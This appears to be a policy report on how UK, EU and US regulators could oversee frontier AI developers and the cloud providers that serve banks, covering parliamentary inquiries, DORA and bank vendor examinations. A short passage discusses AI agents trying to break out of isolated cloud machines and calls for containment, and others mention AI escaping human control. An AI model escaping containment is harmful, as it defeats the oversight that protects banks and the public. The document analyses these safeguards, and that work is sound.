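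Ofcom's powers concern content. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online platforms and search services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal material and of harm to children, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If the act covers a chatbot, Ofcom can demand an assessment of what the chatbot might show users. Ofcom has no power over what the underlying model can do inside a business customer's network or the developer's laboratory.

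So all four could ask sensible questions about the model, but none could demand the results of a test for dangerous capabilities or delay the release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), likewise found that regulators across the British system cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but only when developers agree.

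The white paper acknowledged that some AI risks might fall outside every regulator's remit. It proposed a central government function to monitor them, including existential risks from very advanced AI and risks to biosecurity. Officials in that function could warn ministers that a model was dangerous, but they could not order its developer to act.

### The Treasury Committee's inquiry

The British approach should work best in finance, since financial supervisors already examine firms continuously and have wide powers over them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry into this in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

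The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) harshly criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury. More than 75 per cent of British financial firms used AI, yet the committee thought the three bodies had taken a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026). The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that it also wanted the FCA to publish guidance before 2027 explaining what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers must understand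 the systems they oversee.

Neither request needs new legislation, so the regulators could have run such tests and written such guidance at any time since 2023. Their reluctance is reasonable, because their rules apply whatever technology a firm uses and detailed guidance on AI ages quickly. But senior managers who are accountable for a model would surely want to know how much of it they are expected to understand. The Bank answered the committee in March 2026, and the committee published the collected responses on 16 April, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025).

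Financial regulators had power over the firms but, in the committee's view, were too slow to use it. This weakness differs from the one in the software example, where regulators lacked the power to act on a developer. An explicit mandate from Parliament might help financial regulators act sooner, since it would be harder for them to treat AI as optional work.

### Two committees ask for a new regulator

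The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after a year of taking evidence. Its main complaint is that British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use. Powerful developers can pass liability to the schools, employers and small companies that deploy their systems, which are less able to find or fix faults. This follows quite directly from the 2023 choice to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

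The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) summarises the regulator's proposed powers. It would test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, keep dangerous systems off the market and publish codes that companies must follow. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would become a statutory body. The committee also wants to ban the development of AI powerful enough to escape human control.

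The ICO was less critical of the law than some other witnesses. It told the committee that the problems AI raises for privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". It may well be right, but privacy was not the weakest part of the system, and data protection law does not help with the attack code.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier models and reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, any duty to report incidents and any means of halting unsafe development. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each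 company set its own safety thresholds and judged whether it had met them. The committee proposed that ministers decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the result, if necessary by pausing a training run.

Opponents of a single regulator repeat the 2023 white paper's argument. Lord Harper, who belonged to the government that wrote it, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The law firm Brabners worries that a central body would lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and would embed a one-size-fits-all approach (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026, in *AI & Human Rights*). This is a fair objection to the human rights committee's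 plan, which covers every sector. It is much weaker against a regulator for frontier developers alone, because no existing regulator specialises in them.

### The missing duty, and the other tests

Parliament has never passed the "due regard" duty. Its absence weakens the regulators' authority, because a public body can act only within its statute and ministers cannot enlarge its powers by publishing a principle. If the FCA made a demand based only on the principles, the company could ask a court to quash it. The duty would have given regulators a legal reason to consider the principles and put the principles on a more equal footing with growth. Lord Harper's balance is currently uneven because regulators have statutory duties on growth but not on the AI principles. Pinsent Masons quoted a warning that, under the government's AI action plan, ministers might sideline and override a regulator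 that put people's rights ahead of innovation.

Still, the duty would have done little about frontier developers, because it would have bound regulators, not companies, and would not have widened any regulator's remit. The FCA would have had to have due regard to safety, but it would still have supervised only financial firms. Ministers also acknowledged in 2023 that a regulator could comply by considering a principle carefully and deciding to do nothing. The lack of a duty matters more for someone whose bank refused her a loan on a model's advice than for someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

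Others want to put more than a duty into law. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes giving the principles themselves legal force and reversing the burden of proof in cases of algorithmic discrimination. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has been promoting his own AI bill since 2023, also wants a law based on principles that would apply across all sectors (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

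The standard is deliberately loose, using words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" and leaving the detail to regulators' guidance. The Treasury Committee was still requesting some of that guidance nearly three years later. Nobody has supplied the detail for frontier models, and the business committee lists the absence of defined thresholds as a weakness.

AISI has the expertise to interpret a frontier model's test results, but it sees only what developers choose to show it. The regulators can compel firms to hand over information, but few of their staff could interpret those results. Recent spending has widened the gap between them. The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI a further £120 million to develop standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. That is 12 times what all the regulators shared in 2024. Ofcom and the ICO can impose large fines under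 their own statutes, but no one can fine a company for breaching one of the five AI principles.

### The government's position in December 2026

Politicians have been supportive but vague. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to act on frontier models, but after taking office that year it delayed even the consultation on a bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness expected the bill's scope to be very narrow because the government had spoken of regulating "tomorrow’s models, not today’s".

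Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in Cabinet. In September a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". Business Quarter took this to leave room for further rules in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week after the spokesperson's remark, in a letter to the chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree how far its rules should go.

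A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning from AISI then made the subject urgent. At the end of November Burnham told MPs that AI which improves itself without human direction could be close. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response, a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact's four guardrails would be human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The announcement includes no AI bill, no single regulator and no duty on existing regulators. Like the white paper, it sets out principles and makes a request, this time to governments and developers.

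The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may be an exception. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers proposed adding a clause in October that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Downing Street says the government will pass the bill. If the clause survives and is as broad as Smith describes, this new legislation would provide the power over developers that the four regulators lack.

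## Financial oversight of cloud providers in the EU and the UK

Britain's financial regulators could question a bank about its AI model but had little power over the company that trained it. They had already faced a similar problem with cloud computing. Banks moved their records and payment systems onto computers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and supervisors had to rely mainly on the banks to find out whether those computers would keep working. The EU and the UK have since passed laws that let financial regulators oversee such suppliers directly. The EU's is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation that has applied since January 2025, and the UK's is part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

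The companies that rent computing power to banks also rent it to AI developers, and Google and Microsoft train large models themselves. Power over these companies could therefore help a financial regulator enforce AI safety norms, but the EU and UK laws cover only the services that a company supplies to finance, and this limit determines most of what the regulator could do about AI.

### How the EU decides that a supplier is critical

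DORA's term for a supplier under direct oversight is "critical ICT third-party service provider", where ICT stands for information and communications technology. Under the European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), the European Banking Authority, its counterpart for insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) jointly designate these suppliers on the recommendation of a committee called the Oversight Forum. The agency responsible for the largest share of assets among a supplier's financial customers then becomes its Lead Overseer, so a supplier that mostly serves banks will usually answer to the banking authority.

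ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round of designations. The authorities began by collecting the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts. Together with national supervisors, they then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether firms relied on it for critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. They notified the companies that met the criteria and let each one respond with a reasoned statement. On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. The list still had 19 companies in July 2026, according to National Law Review.

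None of these criteria concerns how dangerous a company's technology is. A supplier of database software that banks cannot replace could easily qualify. An AI laboratory with no financial customers could not, even if its model were alarming. A company that the agencies have not designated may ask them to do so, and an AI developer that sells to banks could use this route, but the agencies would still judge it by how much the financial sector depends on it.

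A designated company from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months if it wants to keep serving EU financial firms. Legislators wanted to ensure that the EU could collect penalties from foreign suppliers. If the agencies ever designated an American AI developer, the same rule would give the Lead Overseer a legal entity in the EU to act against.

### What the Lead Overseer can demand

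The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) provides four powers. The Lead Overseer can:

- request relevant information and documents from the company;
- investigate the company and inspect its premises;
- issue recommendations;
- ask the company afterwards to report what it has done about them.

Articles 38 and 39 of the European Union's regulation set out officials' powers to investigate. Officials may examine and copy records in any medium, summon the company's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. They may interview anyone else who agrees to talk. They may enter the company's offices and data centres and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They normally give notice, but can inspect without it in an emergency or where a warning would defeat the purpose. A company that objects can ask the EU's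 Court of Justice to review the decision that ordered the inspection.

Article 39 limits inspections to systems, networks, devices and data "used for, or contributing to" services for financial firms. An inspector could follow a bank's payment data through a data centre and examine the shared power supply or security software on which the bank's service depends, but would have no obvious ground for opening the records of a research laboratory that rents machines in the same building.

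If a company refuses to supply information, submit to an inspection or report on its remedies, the Lead Overseer must first give it at least 30 days. After that the Lead Overseer has to impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. The maximum is easy to work out. If T is annual turnover, the daily average is T/365, and six months is about 182 days:

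0.01 × (T/365) × 182 ≈ 0.005T

A company with €73 billion in annual turnover would owe up to €2 million a day, or about €364 million if it refused to comply for the full penalty period. That total is 0.5% of its annual turnover, a twentieth of the maximum fine Ofcom can impose under the Online Safety Act. The Lead Overseer must normally publish the penalty, and the publicity may worry a cloud company more than the money because its customers are banks.

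The regulation attaches the daily penalty to the other three powers but not to recommendations. Oddly, a company that follows a recommendation but refuses to report on it may owe millions, while one that ignores the recommendation and truthfully reports that it has done nothing owes no penalty.

### From a recommendation to a cancelled contract

Under Article 35, the Lead Overseer's recommendations can cover matters such as patches, updates, encryption, and any terms in the company's contracts with financial firms that could create a single point of failure. The Lead Overseer can also recommend that the company not use a particular subcontractor, but only if the subcontractor is based outside the EU, its work concerns a financial firm's critical or important functions, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk.

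The company then has 60 days to say that it will comply or to explain why it won't. If it agrees to comply, further rules that the European Union (2025) adopted require it to produce a remediation plan with a deadline for each measure. Under this ordinary comply-or-explain arrangement, the Lead Overseer examines the supplier, but only the national authorities, or the European Central Bank for the largest banks, can give binding orders, and they give them to the financial firms they already supervise.

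Regulators put pressure on a reluctant supplier in stages. If the supplier doesn't respond or gives an inadequate explanation, the Lead Overseer names it publicly and describes the failure, unless publication would do disproportionate damage. National authorities tell the supplier's financial customers about the risks, and those customers must take them into account. A supervisor who thinks a bank has done too little can warn it that a formal decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to suspend its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks, or to end the contract.

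It is doubtful that any supervisor would make banks suspend all use of a large cloud company. By law, supervisors must consider how serious the supplier's failure is, whether it was deliberate, and whether suspension would itself endanger the bank's operations. They must also give the bank time to move. A bank that has run its payment systems on one cloud for ten years cannot leave in a month, and if 40 banks tried to leave together, they might cause the disruption that DORA was meant to prevent. Suspending a single service, such as one hosted AI model, is much more plausible. It would disrupt the banks less, and the threat would be credible to the supplier.

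Even the cooperation between regulators is partly soft law. National authorities must make every effort to follow the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guidelines on DORA oversight cooperation* (2024) or explain within two months why they don't, and those that don't respond are treated as non-compliant. If a supplier rejects a recommendation and national authorities respond differently, the Lead Overseer can send them a non-binding, non-public opinion. A supplier that expects supervisors in different countries not to act together therefore has less reason to follow the recommendation.

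### Britain's regime of binding rules

In the UK, a Treasury minister decides which companies to designate as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they applied to no companies for the first 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any.

The first four UK designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) lists Oracle Corporation UK, Microsoft Ireland Operations, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Google Cloud EMEA. The Treasury was worried about concentration. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 65 per cent of British organisations relied on the same four providers, and an outage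 at one of them could hit many firms at once.

On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated five more critical third parties: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg L.P., Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK. Most specialise in finance. BlackRock, for example, runs a platform called Aladdin that other institutions use to manage their investments. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no maximum.

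The main legal difference from DORA is that British regulators can make rules that a supplier must follow, whereas in the EU a supplier may lawfully decline a recommendation if it explains why. Under the British regime, designated companies must identify and manage the risks to their critical services, and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The regulators can gather information, assess how resilient the services are and, where necessary, write rules for a single named company.

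The 2023 act also relies on different sanctions, using public censure and restrictions or bans on supplying financial firms instead of a daily penalty like the EU's. A British regulator can impose such a restriction directly on the supplier, while under DORA the regulator orders the bank to stop using the supplier. But banning Amazon from serving British banks would hurt the banks as badly as ordering them to leave, so the threat is no easier to carry out. Binding rules do give British regulators a firmer basis for ordinary negotiation, which is how most supervisors get their results.

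The two regimes have the same scope. British oversight covers only the systemic services that each company provides to the financial sector. Banks also remain responsible for choosing and managing their own suppliers, even when those suppliers are designated.

### AI developers and the grounds for designating one

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft, which both train large models, are listed, but regulators chose their cloud subsidiaries because financial firms depend on the infrastructure. The designation gives no regulator general authority over how the parent company trains models.

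In the UK, the Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026 and could not see why designation had taken so long. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She explained that an AI provider could be designated if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. She reported that Treasury officials were gathering evidence on designations, but she named no company. The Treasury has since designated the cloud providers the committee had in mind, but no AI developer in its own right.

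Breeden's ground for designation is broad enough to cover a developer whose model many banks use, but it depends on the banks' use of the model, not on the model's capabilities. Two companies could release equally capable models, both good enough at hacking to worry a government, while British banks use only one of them, for fraud checks. The Treasury would then have a case for designating only that model's developer, although both models pose the same danger to the public. Once designated, the developer would have to keep the fraud-check service running and secure. Regulators would be interested in its hacking evaluations only where they were relevant to that service.

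### How much British finance relies on outside AI

The case for designating an AI provider depends on how far banks rely on it. The best evidence for Britain comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA. It found that third-party systems made up 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, meaning most important to their business. The figure was 35 per cent in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Across all AI systems, the third-party share was 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2022.

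The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 that completed the full version, so the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed after 2024, which may explain some of the rise from 35 to 53 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of all reported systems were highly material, and ten firms accounted for 62 per cent of those, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The headline figure therefore depends heavily on what ten large institutions buy.

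Ten large institutions are still a serious matter for a regulator, and other survey answers raise similar concerns. Only 24 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. For highly material third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The three largest providers of models over the internet accounted for 54 per cent of reported relationships with such providers, and the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79 per cent of reported cloud relationships. Many firms thought their cloud provider was both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Dependence on critical third parties was already a high or severe concern for 40 per cent of respondents, and 63 per cent expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

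Together, the answers make a good argument for direct oversight. A bank that does not understand its vendor's model can tell an examiner little about it, and a contract is poor evidence of how the model will behave under stress.

### A shared model that has to fail safely

Suppose 40 European banks screen payments for fraud with the same language model, which a designated cloud company hosts and sells to them as a service. The company installs a new version that mistakes ordinary salary payments for money laundering, and within hours all 40 banks are blocking wages. Afterwards the Lead Overseer asks the company to show that the model can fail safely, which here means that the banks can keep making payments when the model breaks or behaves strangely.

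The request fits the regulation. The banks are financial firms, the model is a technology service they buy, and the Lead Overseer must assess business continuity and testing, among other areas. She can ask for the company's update schedule, its test results and its plan for returning to an earlier version. If the company refuses, the daily penalty applies. She can also send inspectors to examine the servers that run the model, because the company uses them to serve banks.

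She might then recommend that the company keep the old version running for 30 days after each update, warn banks before a change and rehearse the switch back with them. Article 35 expressly mentions contract terms that prevent single points of failure, and this model is a clear example of one. The company could explain why 30 days is too long and offer 14. If it did nothing, supervisors could ask each bank how it planned to cope with another bad update and, as a last resort, order the banks to suspend their use of this one service temporarily. The banks would go back to their older fraud checks and keep the rest of their cloud contract.

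The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion about vendors that change their models at short notice. Members saw these changes as a possible cause of failures at many firms at once. The consortium brings regulators together with industry, and its members' views are not the Bank's policy. But the FCA has since told firms much the same, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep a fallback and know when they depend on a single model.

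The cloud company's one reasonable objection is that the banks chose the model and should arrange their own fallback, since both regimes leave banks responsible for managing their suppliers. This is only partly right, because a bank cannot keep an old version of the model running on the cloud company's servers. The company therefore has to provide some of the remedy.

Oversight is harder if a separate laboratory trained the model and the cloud company only hosts it. The Lead Overseer has direct power only over the cloud company, which may not know why the update went wrong. If the laboratory counts as the cloud company's subcontractor, the Lead Overseer can demand details of the arrangement and recommend changes to it. If the banks buy the model from the laboratory and only rent servers from the cloud company, the Lead Overseer can do neither, and the agencies would have to designate the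 laboratory itself. They might well have grounds to do so in the example, because 40 banks had just stopped paying wages.

British regulators could reach the same result with fewer steps. They could write a rule on notice periods and fallbacks for that company's service to banks, and the company would have to follow it.

### A developer with no safety framework

Suppose the same cloud company rents thousands of chips to a start-up that is training a frontier model. The start-up has no financial customers and has not published a safety framework of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. The Lead Overseer recommends that the cloud company deny the start-up computing power until it publishes one. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would welcome this, since a developer cannot train a frontier model without chips. But the recommendation is legally doubtful on almost every point.

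The recommendation concerns a service to the start-up, whereas Article 35 covers the security of services provided to financial firms and the terms on which those firms receive them. A Commission text circulated by the Council of the EU likewise describes the overseers' task as monitoring suppliers in the context of their services to the financial sector. The list of subjects for recommendations is not closed, so the Lead Overseer has some room to add to it, but only for the purposes of the oversight regime.

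DORA also protects the cloud company's customers that fall outside its scope, such as the start-up. The Lead Overseer must try to minimise disruption to them and, before issuing a recommendation, must give the company 30 days to show how it would affect them. In the fraud example, any disruption to other customers would be a side effect that the company could work to reduce. Here, the recommendation can work only if the company cuts off a customer.

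The provision on subcontractors further weakens her position. Legislators considered when an overseer may recommend that a supplier avoid dealing with another company, and they allowed it for subcontractors based outside the EU that support critical financial functions, on the three conditions described above. A court would probably infer that they did not mean to give her a wider, unstated power to choose a supplier's customers.

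She might reply that a dangerous model could be used to attack banks. This is her best argument, and it has some official support. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) concluded that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability. But before this start-up harmed a bank, its model would have to become capable of serious attacks, someone would have to get hold of it and turn it on a bank, and the bank's defences would have to fail. The missing framework is weak evidence for any of this, because a careful developer might not have written one and a careless developer might have published an impressive one. By the same reasoning, the Lead Overseer could ask the company to cut off a university that teaches hacking.

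Finally, the cloud company could decline to follow the recommendation without penalty. The Lead Overseer could publish its disagreement if it found the company's explanation inadequate. As a last resort, supervisors could order banks to leave a cloud that was serving them well, but they would have to justify interrupting payments and pensions to put pressure on a start-up that none of those banks had ever dealt with. A British regulator could make a binding rule, whereas the EU's overseer can only recommend, but the rule would still have to concern a systemic service to the financial sector, which the start-up does not buy.

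The Lead Overseer might be able to justify asking a cloud company to show that an AI system running on one customer's machines cannot break out and reach the systems that banks use. Such a request concerns the security of a service to financial firms, whoever the other customer is. The Overseer might recommend stronger separation between bank systems and machines that run experimental AI agents, or faster alerts when an agent tries to cross the boundary. Some AI developers would then train their models under better containment without any instruction from a financial regulator. A start-up could still train without a safety framework, but its mistakes would be less likely to spread through the cloud.

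A financial overseer has no power to make the refusal request, but other laws may allow such a request, since DORA does not change the European Union's other rules for cloud companies.

### Reach, skill and political support

Both regimes have much stronger legal authority than Britain's five AI principles. Legislators wrote the powers solely to protect the resilience of financial services and specified who holds them. An overseer therefore has a secure legal basis for pursuing that purpose but soon exceeds its authority if it pursues others.

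The EU and UK regimes reach further than they first appear to. Their lists name companies that own a large part of the computing infrastructure on which frontier AI depends, and both regimes can cover American-owned companies. Overseers can examine these companies but can see only a limited part of what happens on their infrastructure.

The standards are fairly precise for ordinary technology, so an examiner can check whether a company installed a patch or rehearsed a recovery. For AI, the regulators would have to agree on what a safe failure looks like, and the consortium's members were still discussing whether people share an understanding of this. Defining a safe failure is manageable for fraud screening, where a bank can count the payments the model wrongly blocked. Nobody has a comparable measure for a model that might help someone build a weapon, and neither regime requires one.

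The strongest feature of this oversight is probably access to information, especially in the EU, where suppliers face financial penalties for refusing to provide it. The Lead Overseer works with a joint examination team for each supplier, drawn from the EU agencies and the national authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. DORA requires the team to have expertise in technology and operational risk, which is well suited to examining a data centre but is only part of what an examiner needs to assess a frontier model. Funding is less of a problem than it was for the British regulators that shared £10 million, because designated suppliers pay the full cost of EU oversight in proportion to their turnover. The agencies could therefore charge suppliers for any AI specialists they brought in for this work.

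A company that refuses to cooperate faces moderate fines and, as a last resort, a penalty that is severe in theory. Publicity and customers' concerns are likely to influence it more than either penalty. But these pressures work best on a supplier that banks could replace, and the regimes designate suppliers precisely because banks can't easily replace them.

Political support for the existing task is solid, but there is little sign of appetite for more. All four companies that the Treasury designated in July publicly welcomed the decision, which may indicate that they expect the rules to be a light burden. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told UK Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that his priority was to use the powers he already had and that he was not asking for new ones over AI. In the EU, the European Commission must review DORA's designation criteria and report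 to the European Parliament and the Council by 17 January 2028, with a proposal for new legislation if it thinks one is needed. That would be the time to decide whether dependence on a few AI models deserves its own criterion. Power over a cloud company's customers outside finance would be a much larger change, and DORA does not list it among the subjects of the review.

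## Bank examiners, technology vendors and the response to Claude Mythos

American bank examiners have been able to examine the work that outside suppliers do for banks since 1962, sixty years before the EU passed DORA. Congress wrote the Bank Service Company Act when small banks were starting to share computers, so that a bank could not avoid examination by sending its bookkeeping elsewhere. Unlike the European and British laws, the act does not require a supplier to be designated first, so it covers a supplier as soon as it does the relevant work for a bank. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in the software banks run on, and financial authorities had to work out what they could ask for, and from whom.

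### Examining a supplier as if it were the bank

Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank has someone else perform certain services, its federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. This power belongs to the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The services covered include sorting checks, computing interest, preparing statements and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions".

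Suppose a bank pays an AI developer to sort its transactions and flag suspicious ones. An examiner could ask the developer how it tests each update to that service, who can see the bank's data and what happens if the model goes down. The examiner could not use the same power to demand an unreleased model's results on a biological weapons test, because no bank uses that model. There is also some doubt about which services the power covers. Flagging transactions is close to a statistical function, but drafting advertisements with a chatbot is much less like anything on the list of covered services.

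The Federal Reserve used this power on a cloud provider in April 2019, when examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. The examiners wanted to know how Amazon backed up its systems and kept them running. Singh (2019), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops but take nothing away. Officials later requested more documents. Amazon first wanted to know how they would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long, according to Banking Dive. A bank that answered its examiner this way would be in trouble. Amazon had some reason for caution, since most of its customers are not banks, but the exchange suggests that it did not treat the examiners as a bank would, even though the statute lets them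 examine a vendor's services as if the bank performed them.

Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee was taking the personal data of 106 million Capital One card applicants from Amazon's servers. The examiners came from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch, which also supervised Capital One. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* noted that they seemed not to have known about the theft. It would be unfair to blame them much, because they had come to look at backups and the thief got in through a badly configured firewall that was Capital One's responsibility. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks of its move to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon.

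After the breach, the FDIC's chair spoke of her agency's "limited ability" to examine outside providers. CFO Dive reported that two members of Congress had urged regulators to consider designating the three largest cloud companies as systemically important. Designation would have brought American law closer to DORA, but regulators did not take that step. In November 2019 the Federal Reserve was still considering whether to start examining data-storage providers, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*, although it had already examined the largest. A Federal Reserve official later said it was hiring staff to examine cloud companies on site. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the later visits went better.

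### How examiners use guidance that binds nobody

Most supervision takes place inside the bank, where examiners rely heavily on guidance. The best-known guidance on models is the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, published jointly with the OCC in April 2011. It concerned model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and have each one challenged by people who had not built it and who had enough knowledge and standing to force changes. These people would check the theory behind the model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to do the same for models bought from a vendor, and also plan for losing the vendor.

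Comparing predictions with outcomes is the easiest of these checks to show in numbers. Suppose a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 small-business loans will default, which is 200 loans. If the defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

By the end of the year, 500 businesses have defaulted, about 21 standard deviations more than predicted. Defaults cluster in recessions, so the true standard deviation is larger than 14, but no reasonable validator would attribute the gap to chance.

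An examiner who finds that the bank kept lending on this model can rely on the federal law against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, without accusing the bank of breaching SR 11-7. Lending on a model known to be broken may well count as such a practice. SR 11-7 describes sound practice, so both sides know in advance what is expected, but the legal force comes from the statute. The examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written instruction to fix a weakness by a given date. A bank that neglects it may receive a lower supervisory rating, which can hold up mergers, and eventually a formal order that a court will enforce.

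The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a lighter text, aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion makes some sense, because a default model produces a number that a validator can compare with actual outcomes, while an assistant that answers customers' questions produces text, which nobody has agreed how to score. But these are the systems banks most need advice on. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies promised a request for information on the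 subject.

The OCC and FDIC also described the new guidance's force slightly differently. The OCC told banks that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The FDIC's version is closer to how supervision works. KPMG's *Model risk management* explains that supervisors will criticize a bank when its weak risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of law.

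By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations, without waiting for written guidance on generative AI, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that officials fear formal guidance would soon be out of date, so they rely on broad principles for now. Banks therefore have little idea which answers examiners will accept.

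### Three limits on what guidance can do

In 2021 the banking agencies adopted a rule that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. Examiners may not criticise a bank or take enforcement action merely because it departed from guidance, though they may still cite guidance to explain what safe conduct would have been. The rule therefore changes little in the loan example, where the bank's practice was dangerous in itself, but it matters a great deal for a norm with no statute behind it. If the agencies advised banks to buy AI only from developers with published safety frameworks, an examiner who wanted to criticise a bank for buying from another developer would have to show that the purchase was unsafe for that bank.

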